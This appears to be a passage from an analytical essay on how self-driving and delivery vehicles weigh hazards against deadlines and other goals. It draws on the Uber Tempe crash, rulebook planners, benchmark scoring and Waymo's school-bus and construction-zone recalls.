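The 0.5 seconds assumed for the van has to cover everything between the decision to brake and the brakes engaging. A small delay in the data can postpone that decision by much more than the delay itself. *LAVQA* (2025), a study of vehicles that share control with a person, measured how late a system registered a collision risk above its threshold. In a simulated right turn, a latency of 100 milliseconds delayed this by 0.29 seconds, and 200 milliseconds by 0.75 seconds. At 300 milliseconds or more, the estimated risk never crossed the threshold before the collision.

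End-to-end systems can fail to act even when their internal state shows a hazard. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested driving models that reason before they output a plan. The researchers could use a model's internal state to almost perfectly distinguish scenes with a hazard from matched scenes without one (a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Yet the plan intruded on the hazard in every scene evaluated at 8 to 12 metres.

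In 24 simulated scenes where another car stopped and only braking could prevent a collision, the model hit the car 54% of the time without added guidance and never with it. The test was small, but it suggests that how quickly a detector reacts can be a poor guide to how quickly the vehicle does. In the best-documented case on a real road, the software detected a person more than five seconds before the collision and had still not braked for her when the operator took over.

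### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, but no crosswalk where she crossed. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the SUV's data.

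| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
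| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The SUV was about 107 metres away at the first detection. Even with a half-second delay, gentle braking at about 2 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. The sensors had provided enough warning, but the software took too long to respond.

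The main problem was that each time the object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and predicted its path as if it had just appeared. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the software began to build a new history, but it also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and even that label would not have given her a goal of crossing the road, because the design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

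Uber's software labelled unidentified objects "other". It gave them no goal, assumed they were stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path. That assumption would be right for a tyre or a flattened box, but it meant that the software could recognize the danger to a person walking towards the SUV's lane only after she had reached it.

Losing an object's history can lead to a collision even when there is no confusion over labels. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulations in which the car ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and the controller treated it as new when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27% of the highway runs ended in a collision. At its speed, the van would travel 13 metres in 0.6 seconds.

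A backup system can act on an object's position alone. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate monitor that has its own lidar and can brake the vehicle independently. It can order a stop once an object has been in the vehicle's path for a set number of scans, before it has a reliable estimate of the object's speed. If the object is already close and blocks enough of the path, the monitor does not wait for more scans.

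Such a rule suits the van's stationary shape. In Tempe it would probably have acted late, since the woman began to enter the SUV's path only about 1.5 seconds before impact. To brake earlier, the software had to predict that she would keep walking, which required her tracking history.

### The one-second pause

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software's plan to steer around her on the right no longer worked, and it classified the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed, to prevent a collision. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so the second limit concerned how quickly braking force could increase.

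In an emergency, Uber's software first held back braking for one second, a delay the company had introduced because of false alarms. During this delay, called action suppression, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

If the danger remained after one second, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when that would only soften the impact.

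These rules worked badly together. If avoiding a stationary object already requires braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, it requires even harder braking after another second at nearly the same speed. The pause therefore almost guaranteed that the software would classify the collision as unavoidable and not brake hard, unless the object moved away or had never been there. The pause filtered out false positives effectively, but it also removed the response to real hazards.

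In Tempe, the pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the software planned a gradual slowdown. Allowing it to brake to soften the impact would have made little difference by then, because under the jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed, 0.2 seconds of braking reduces speed by only about 0.2 mph.

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, and other developers share it. *Vision Zero* (2019) notes that manufacturers tune automatic emergency braking to an extremely low rate of false positives and accept many more false negatives. That tradeoff is easier to defend when an attentive driver is already controlling the car, but Uber applied a similar one to a system that did all of the driving.

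### What earlier braking could have done

Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. If braking increases from zero at a constant jerk j, the speed falls by ½jt² after t seconds. *Vision Zero* gives formulas of this kind for braking with limited jerk. At a jerk of 5 metres per second cubed, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach the full 7 metres per second squared, which is longer than the time the SUV had left before impact.

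| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 39 mph |
| Old limits (jerk 5 m/s³, braking 7 m/s²) | 35 mph |
| Later jerk limit (20 m/s³), braking 7 m/s² | 23 mph |
| Later jerk limit, full grip of the road (about 9 m/s²) | 16 mph |

Apart from the recorded 39 mph, these are idealised estimates. They assume that the brakes responded at once and that the SUV was travelling at a constant 43.2 mph before braking, although it was already slowing slightly for a planned turn. The last row uses 0.92 g, the average deceleration police found the SUV could achieve at the site. A real system would need time to react, so the true speeds would probably have been higher.

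Even so, removing the pause without changing the jerk limit would have achieved little. An impact at 35 mph has about 80% of the energy of one at 39 mph, while an impact at 23 mph has a little over a third. Jerk limits are set partly for comfort, and a developer could easily overlook one when estimating how quickly a vehicle can respond to a person.

By the same method, the SUV had to begin braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop under the old limits, or about 1.6 seconds before under the later jerk limit. The software did not place the woman even partly in the SUV's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. Stronger braking could have made the collision less severe, but the software would have had to predict her path better for the SUV to stop in time.

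The SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 cases and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

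In the cases without a collision, slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The estimates in the table do not include this effect. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. The NTSB also cites track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, in which the same car model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

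### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with new software. It kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. In emergencies, it braked even if that could only reduce the impact. Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. It also moved its radars to a different frequency and then left Volvo's emergency braking on.

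Uber removed action suppression in stages, first shortening the pause to less than a second and testing the effect before dropping it. This is a sensible way to change a threshold because a sudden rise in false braking would show up while the change was still small.

Uber's claim to the NTSB that false braking had not increased is plausible, but tests at up to 25 mph are weak evidence of how the software would behave at 45 mph, the top speed in Tempe. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph, so a false detection 20 metres ahead would be an emergency only at the higher speed. The slower tests therefore gave the software fewer chances to brake hard for a false detection, which the pause had been meant to prevent.

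Uber also ran the crash data through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that the new version correctly classified the woman at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, and would have prevented the crash. However, Uber ran the test itself, on a case its engineers already knew well, and the software included other changes. The result suggests that the new version could handle this crash, but it cannot show how much each change contributed or how the software would handle a different unidentified object.

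### The operator and the probable cause

Uber's justification for the pause depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards the centre console, where the phone was, for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and back up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

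The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and prevent the crash. It said the probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the system because of her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

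The NTSB found that the software's design, which ruled out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable, had increased the risk of testing, but it did not name the design as the probable cause. It also found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and that they get worse as the system improves. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, which let it run more cars. A driverless van has no operator, so if its software pauses for a second at 50 mph, it travels 22 metres with nobody ready to brake.

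## Ranking hazards against deadlines and other goals

Stopping for the dark shape could also make one of the van's parcels late. A planner that uses a weighted sum can include a missed deadline as another term, alongside risk, delay and discomfort.

### What a late fee does to the threshold

Suppose the delivery company pays $500 for a late parcel, and stopping makes lateness 10 percentage points more likely. Stopping then adds an expected cost of $50, so a needless stop costs $52 instead of $2. The threshold rises from about 1 in 100,000 to 52 / 200,052, or about 26 in 100,000.

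Now suppose the shape has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, so driving on has an expected harm of $20. Without the fee, the van would stop, because stopping costs only about $2. The fee raises that cost to about $52, so the van drives on even though the shape is just as dangerous.

The result is less extreme if the car can also slow down. If slowing makes lateness one percentage point more likely, its cost when the shape is harmless rises from $0.20 to $5.20. The $8 of expected harm that remains brings the total to about $13, which makes slowing the cheapest of the three responses. The fee has still changed the cheapest response from stopping to slowing, and it has made a needless stop or slowdown 26 times as expensive.

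The effect also depends on the time of day. In the table, a full stop takes 30 seconds, and the van's arrival time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of two minutes.

| Expected arrival | Extra chance of lateness from a stop | Threshold for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes early | 0.2 points | 1.4 in 100,000 |
| 4 minutes early | 1.7 points | 5.3 in 100,000 |
| On the deadline | 9.9 points | 26 in 100,000 |
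| 4 minutes late | 1.1 points | 3.6 in 100,000 |

The van is least cautious when its predicted arrival is right at the deadline. Once it is very likely to be late, another stop adds little to the expected fee. A charge of $10 per minute late would avoid this drop in caution near the deadline, because a 30-second stop would always add $5 for a van that was already late.

The company saves the $500 fee while somebody else bears the risk. The fee is also a payment from the company to its customer, so most of it is not a loss to society. Both points weaken the defense an economist might give for the weighted sum, that the $500 is real money and spending $52 to avoid $20 of harm is wasteful. If a late parcel costs the customer $10 in inconvenience, the stop adds only $1 of expected cost, and the threshold should be about 1.5 in 100,000.

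### Deadlines outside the planner's costs

A dispatcher can raise the van's target speed without changing how it weighs hazards against delay. At 55 mph instead of 50, the van would save about 65 seconds over ten miles. It would have 1.1 seconds to identify the object, instead of 1.7, before it had to brake at 6 metres per second squared. If it hit the object without braking, it would have 21% more energy. A strict hazard threshold does not prevent this, because the van is already going faster when it detects the object.

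The Bench2Drive-Speed benchmark tests driving at a user-specified speed on 48 simulated routes, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). It scores how closely the car matches that speed, while the usual measures still penalize infractions.

An end-to-end system can learn during training to drive with more or less urgency. *GuideFlow* (2025) and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) give their networks a progress score between 0 and 1 with each training example. After training, an operator can set the score close to 1 to make the driving more aggressive. A company could do this whenever a van was running late, without knowing which objects the van would no longer brake for.

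Rewarding punctuality in training can also teach a van to ignore dangerous objects, because late deliveries are common and dangerous objects are rare. Suppose a developer trains the van on 10,000 simulated shapes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. A network that never stops for the shapes avoids about 1,000 late fees. In 37% of such runs it also hits nothing dangerous, so nothing in training would discourage it from ignoring them.

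Finally, a deadline can be built into the schedule. *Towards Autonomous and Safe Last-mile Deliveries with AI-augmented Self-driving Delivery Robots* (Shaklab, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2023) describes routing software that lets each customer choose a time window and minimizes the customers' total waiting time. The software allows for each journey taking longer or shorter than expected by up to a fixed amount, partly because of encounters with pedestrians. In trials on a university campus, a single robot made its deliveries within the chosen windows.

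If a delivery van makes four needless 30-second stops on a typical route, the schedule needs two extra minutes to absorb them. Without those minutes, cautious driving will regularly make parcels late, and managers will have a reason to ask for a higher hazard threshold, even if the planner has no information about deadlines. Adding the two minutes uses some of the company's driving time but exposes nobody to extra risk.

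### Strict priority and rulebooks

Under strict priority, the planner compares its options on the most important goal first and uses a lower goal only to break a tie. If avoiding harm to people ranks above punctuality, the late fee has no effect on whether the van stops for the shape, whether the fee is $500 or $5 million. (Urgent medical deliveries are harder, since lateness can then harm someone too.)

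The best-known version comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer owned by the car-parts company Aptiv. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a score for how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with zero for full compliance. A rule against speeding might score how long the car spent above the limit. A rule against harming people might score the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as much as possible.

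A rulebook is a ranked set of rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it does worse on, it does better on a higher-ranked one. If every rule has its own rank, this works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match. Two rules can also share a rank, and developers can then merge them into a weighted sum. A rulebook can therefore let a planner trade comfort against travel time without letting it trade either against a person's safety.

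The order of the lower rules also matters. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a stationary obstacle partly blocks the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane line to give it more room. The car crosses the line if clearance ranks above lane keeping, and squeezes past if lane keeping ranks above clearance. It doesn't stop in either case, because the rule against being blocked ranks above both. That may be right when the obstacle is a parked car, but if the van had the same ranking and no separate collision rule, it would always try to get past the dark shape.

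A strict ranking can also make a collision worse. In another experiment, the planner of a research car travelling at 9.5 metres per second received false data showing two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car could not avoid both. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered into the opposite lane, where the car had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding at-fault collisions ranked higher, it kept the car in its lane, where the impact would be faster. A weighted sum could have given fault some importance without letting it outweigh every increase in impact speed, however large.

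Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. Their illustration ranked human safety first and comfort and progress last. They considered every other ranking open to debate, and argued that regulators should settle the ones that affect safety and liability after public discussion, instead of leaving them to engineers.

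### Would strict priority forbid driving?

Rulebooks compare definite outcomes, which often tie. Every path on which the car hits nobody scores zero on the harm rule, so lower-ranked rules can decide among those paths. The van has to compare probabilities instead, and its options rarely tie because almost none has exactly zero risk. Driving at 49 mph is slightly safer than driving at 50, and 48 is slightly safer than 49. If any reduction in risk outweighs any amount of progress, the van should never leave the depot.

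Driving models that receive similar instructions tend to become too cautious. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) reports that language models told to avoid any action that risked a collision often slowed down or did nothing, even where a human would probably have sped up. *Vision and Language* (2026) warns that a planner that gives too much weight to words such as "stop" can freeze where it would be safe to proceed. Neither paper used a strict ranking, but both show that excessive caution is a practical problem.

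The usual reply is to add a tolerance, so that the planner treats small differences in risk as ties. Suppose the tolerance is $2 of expected harm, and driving on towards an unidentified shape would cause $200,000 of harm if the shape is dangerous. If the chance of that is 1 in 200,000, driving on has an expected harm of $1. This ties with stopping, so the van carries on to save time. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $20, and the van stops whatever the late fee is.

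With only those two options, the van switches to stopping at 1 in 100,000, which is the original threshold. The developer must therefore still choose a number under strict priority, but that number stays the same when a parcel is nearly late. This seems to me a strong reason to prefer strict priority for deadlines, although it does not show that the number is right.

A tolerance can also leave the planner with no best option if it compares options in pairs. Suppose a shape has an expected harm of $3 if the van drives on, $1.20 if it slows and nothing if it stops. Driving on beats slowing because their harms differ by less than the tolerance and driving on is faster. Slowing beats stopping for the same reason. But stopping beats driving on, because the $3 difference exceeds the tolerance. The planner can avoid this cycle by comparing every option with the safest one. It then rules out driving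 on, and the van slows down.

Small risks can also add up. A van that drove over 100 shapes a day, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of hitting something dangerous. The developer therefore has to consider the number of encounters when choosing the tolerance.

### Planners that rank first and trade off later

Several planners combine a ranking with a tolerance, even if their designers describe them differently. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner excludes paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, then uses a weighted sum to choose among the rest. *RESPOND* (2025) describes a planner that prioritizes avoiding a collision when its risk score for the areas ahead and behind reaches 0.75, and driving style and comfort when the score is lower.

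How much protection the ranking gives depends on where the limit is set. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a planner that adds a very large fixed penalty when the probability of a collision exceeds 0.05. Below that, the planner trades risk against speed and comfort. This limit is 5,000 times the van's threshold, so a shape with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous would fall well below it, and a late fee could change the decision.

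A separate monitor can enforce the ranking from outside the planner. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Last-Mile Delivery Vehicles in Urban-like Environment* (Aslam, Aniculaesei and colleagues, 2024) describes a delivery vehicle whose monitor switches it to a restricted or fail-safe mode when the driving system violates a safety requirement. If such a monitor has no access to the delivery schedule, a deadline cannot influence it directly. The monitor still needs a definition of a violation, which again involves a threshold.

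Developers can also use rules as feedback in training, but this gives a weaker guarantee. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) turned parts of the UK Highway Code into logical rules on speed, following distance and priority between road users. Training with these rules raised the share of checks that their best model passed from 92.9% to 97.6%. The model broke no priority rule in the samples they evaluated, but it still failed some checks. A strict ranking would allow those failures only when a more important rule required them.

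### How benchmarks score progress

Researchers compare planners on benchmarks, and each benchmark has to decide how much progress is worth relative to a collision. NAVSIM, which uses recorded traffic, gives each scene a score between 0 and 1. *ASSCG* (2026) states the formula for its first version as

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time before a possible collision, and C measures comfort. According to *iPad* (2025), NC is 0 if the car hits a road user but 0.5 if it hits a static object. TTC falls to 0 if the car comes within one second of a collision at its current speed, and C falls to 0 if, among other things, the car brakes harder than 4.05 metres per second squared.

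Because NC multiplies everything else, no amount of progress can make up for hitting a person in the same scene. This resembles strict priority, but only until researchers average the scores across scenes. The test covers 12,146 scenes, according to *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), so a collision in one of them can lose at most that scene's single point, and small gains in progress elsewhere can make up for it.

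In the van example, the van needs about four seconds to reach the shape, which is also how long NAVSIM simulates, so suppose the scene starts slightly later to include any collision. If gentle braking reduces the van's progress by a quarter, it scores (5 × 0.75 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 0.90. Driving on scores 1 if the shape is a shadow and 0 if it is a person. Braking therefore lowers the score by about 0.10 for a shadow and raises it by about 0.90 for a person.

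The threshold that maximizes the average score is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90), or 10%, which is 10,000 times the van's threshold. For a tyre, which counts as a static object, the threshold is about 15%. The NAVSIM score was not meant as a safety threshold, but *iPad* also uses it to train a planner, and a planner trained this way could learn to take such risks.

NAVSIM also understates the harm of false braking. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, and the score excludes collisions that happen while the car is stationary. If the van stopped for a shadow and the vehicle behind ran into it, the van would lose points for progress and possibly comfort, but none for the crash. The second version of NAVSIM adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights, and replaces the comfort measure.

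Bench2Drive runs a simulation in which other traffic can respond, and scores each drive by multiplying the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the factors as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for driving too slowly. Driving too slowly twice would therefore multiply the score by 0.49, slightly worse than hitting a pedestrian once. However, *SimLingo* (2025) states that Bench2Drive ignores the low-speed penalty and measures speed separately, so researchers may be applying different versions.

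There is good reason to measure a car's progress. *SimLingo* notes that an earlier benchmark had no penalty for low speed, and most models drove very slowly because this made other traffic easier to handle. Evaluations can also reward standing still by accident. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time a car spent standing still, so a van that kept stopping because it mistook shadows for hazards could get an excellent comfort score.

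### Telling a driving model to hurry

Some newer systems accept spoken or written requests, so a passenger or dispatcher can ask the car to hurry. In *Jev with Foresight*, Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) tested five conditions: the request "I'm late for a meeting, please get me there quickly", requests to drive gently, to stop and to ram another car, and no request. Two automated cars drove through each of 50 simulated highway merges under each condition, giving 500 results. The same decision model chose actions using either a description of the scene or a list of what each possible action would lead to over the next two seconds.

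A repeat of the test used 100 scenes from recorded highway traffic and one automated car. The collision rates in the table combine all five conditions.

| Test and information given | Average speed, no request | Average speed, hurry | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated merge, scene description | 45 mph | 58 mph | 26.0% |
| Simulated merge, predicted consequences | 43 mph | 60 mph | 2.4% |
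| Recorded traffic, scene description | 15 mph | 25 mph | 48.2% |
| Recorded traffic, predicted consequences | 14 mph | 19 mph | 2.8% |

In the simulated merge, the car with predictions hurried as much as the car without them and crashed far less often. But in recorded traffic it hurried less, so some of its safety may have come from not fully following the request to hurry. Qu and colleagues do not report collisions for the hurry request alone, so their results cannot show how much danger the request added.

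Their system works much like strict priority with a tolerance. Its instructions forbid any action predicted to cause a collision, or to bring the car within 1.5 seconds of one, if a safe action exists. Among the safe actions, it should choose the one that best fits the request. In the merge tests, it followed its instructions in 98.7% of decisions where a safe action existed. At two decisions a second, that would be a lapse roughly every 40 seconds, although only one of its 12 collisions followed such a lapse. The system received the true positions of the other vehicles, so it never had to handle an unidentified object.

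*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports no collisions in 25 simulated episodes under a command to drive fast. With so few episodes, the true collision rate could still be as high as 12% per episode by the 3/n rule. *PADriver* (2025) found that its fast mode covered more distance at higher speed but succeeded less often and had a higher crash risk.

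Training data may teach a model that hurrying means driving aggressively. For *PersonaDrive* (2026), 15 people drove the same simulated routes in different styles. In the aggressive style, they had to tailgate, cut off merging vehicles, and drive as fast as possible without crashing. They averaged 17.5 mph, compared with 13.2 mph in the neutral style. *Drive My Way* (2026) treats "I'm in a hurry" as an aggressive instruction, and its car turns left through tighter gaps in response. A passenger who says this may only want a faster route.

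A request to hurry can also have the opposite effect. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, whether a car should cross a double solid line to overtake a cyclist while another vehicle approached. They varied the gap to that vehicle, the time spent behind the cyclist, the traffic behind, the length of the explanation and whether the passenger was in a hurry. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times, collecting 3,600 decisions.

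Mentioning that the passenger was in a hurry cut the odds of overtaking by 58%. In the statistical model's baseline case, the chance of overtaking fell from 12.4% to 5.6%. The instructions required GPT-4.1 always to put avoiding physical harm first, and the mention of hurry may have made its choices more cautious, but the experiment didn't test this. Asking for a short explanation reduced overtaking much more, to 0.2% in the same baseline case, and a developer could hardly rely on a ranking that changes with the length of the answer.

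Hurrying may also save very little time. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues had a language model set their planner's weights in response to requests during a simulated merge. For "I am running super late, be super fast", the model kept the weights on speed and risk at their values for normal driving, but it reduced the weights on smoothness and raised the target speed from 22 to 34 mph. Traffic kept the car's average speed to about 8 mph, and the merge took 10.0 seconds, compared with 10.4 seconds when the request was to be conservative.

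The one reported collision happened in a different merge and was not caused by a request to hurry. The language model had set the weights from an incorrect description, in which the car had already merged and faced no immediate risk of collision. The car still had to yield to another vehicle and then merge. The large fixed penalty for risks above 0.05 did not prevent the crash.

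## Recorded cases in which another goal outweighed a hazard

Some driverless cars have driven past a hazard because their software gave another goal priority. A bystander can't tell these cases from ones in which the car failed to detect the hazard, because the car drives on either way. A planner always has some goal that favors moving forward. Another goal outweighed the hazard only if the software had registered the danger, or a rule that guards against it, and the car moved anyway.

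Two of Waymo's recall filings come closest to documenting cases in which another goal outweighed a hazard, because Waymo itself attributes the vehicles' behaviour to what the software prioritized. The flood recall does not qualify because Waymo has not published the cause.

### School buses

Wilkins notes in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* that passing a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out is a serious traffic violation in all 50 states. The law protects children an approaching driver cannot yet see, such as one about to step out from in front of the bus.

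In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo attributes this to features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, its software could calculate that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then drove on to clear the way.

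Those features already existed. The trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. Waymo does not describe the change, but a hypothetical example shows how it could trigger an older rule. Suppose the rule makes the car move if the software estimates a more than 50% chance that the driver of a priority vehicle behind or beside it wants to pull away. If the old software estimated 10% for a stopped school bus and the new software estimates 60%, the same rule that previously had no effect now sends the car past the stop arm.

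The van could fail in the same way if an ambulance came up behind it after it had stopped short of the dark shape. If the rule to make way for ambulances ranked above avoiding the hazard, the van would drive over the shape. The rule is sensible, but the van should use it only to choose among safe ways of making way, such as pulling onto the verge.

Waymo does not explain whether its planner compared costs or followed a ranking. A weighted sum with sensible figures should not have produced this behaviour. If passing the bus had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a child, even after allowing for the car's ability to brake, the expected harm at $10 million per death would be $100, while holding up a bus for half a minute costs perhaps a few dollars. Either the planner greatly underestimated the risk, possibly because it counted only the children it could detect, or the rule against blocking other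 vehicles could override the comparison.

Waymo reports that its updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for the bus, which suggests that the earlier software ranked these two goals wrongly. Waymo also points out that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while the cars drove past. That would have helped the cars avoid a child in plain view, but would have helped much less with one hidden by the bus.

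Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and to no collisions. NHTSA puts the fleet's driving at 2 million miles a week, which works out to about one citation per 1.2 million miles. This rate is not very informative, because most of those miles involved no school bus and a car is cited only if somebody records and reports the violation. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing contains no figures for human drivers or for Waymo's cars.

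The priority rule also cannot explain every violation. According to Waymo, the first known event of this kind happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents with the city's school buses since May. Any before the August release must have had another cause. Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating an increase in such incidents, which implies that some had happened earlier.

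The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles. In one, a Waymo drove past a school bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car and while the student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that what is apparently the same car stopped briefly before proceeding. That matches the pattern in the recall, but Waymo has not publicly tied this incident to the priority rule.

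Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after the installation. Either the fix corrected the ranking and something else caused most of those incidents, or it did not and the priority rule may account for many more than the 12 citations. Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB is also investigating.

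### Closed freeway lanes

In the school bus recall, the software prioritized courtesy to other traffic over a safety rule. In Waymo's freeway recalls, the software may instead have ranked one hazard above another. The table lists the incidents that Waymo reported in 2026.

| Date | Incidents | What the cars did | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Did not recognize the signs |
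| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Wrongly prioritized other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Failed to recognize and avoid closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered freeway lanes closed with cones | Failed to recognize and avoid closed lanes |

The first two rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. In the six Phoenix incidents, the software did not recognize the signs, so the planner could not have weighed the closure against another goal.

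The cause of the seven Bay Area incidents is less clear. Waymo attributes them to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" "and/or" a failure to recognize the construction zone. It does not say which cause applied to which incident, so the prioritization may have been at fault in all seven or in only one or two. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* opens by describing the incidents in both states as recognition failures, which fits Phoenix but omits the other cause Waymo gives for the Bay Area.

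Waymo's later description of the remedy makes it more likely that the software ranked hazards wrongly. In the first version of the filing, submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised only that the cars would get better at detecting and avoiding construction zones, and that it would introduce new operating procedures. In the amended version of 2 July, it added that the new software would "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards". Waymo would be unlikely to change the ranking if it had found it to be correct.

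The update also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, the same middle option that helped the van.

Waymo does not identify the other hazards, which may have included slow vehicles or debris in the car's own lane. A car that detects such a hazard and a gap between two cones could easily plan a path through the gap, especially if its planner assigns little or no penalty to entering the closed lane. The van would face the same choice if the lane beside the dark shape were coned off. Steering around the shape would remove a small chance of hitting something dangerous, but it would take the van at 50 mph into a lane where people may be working.

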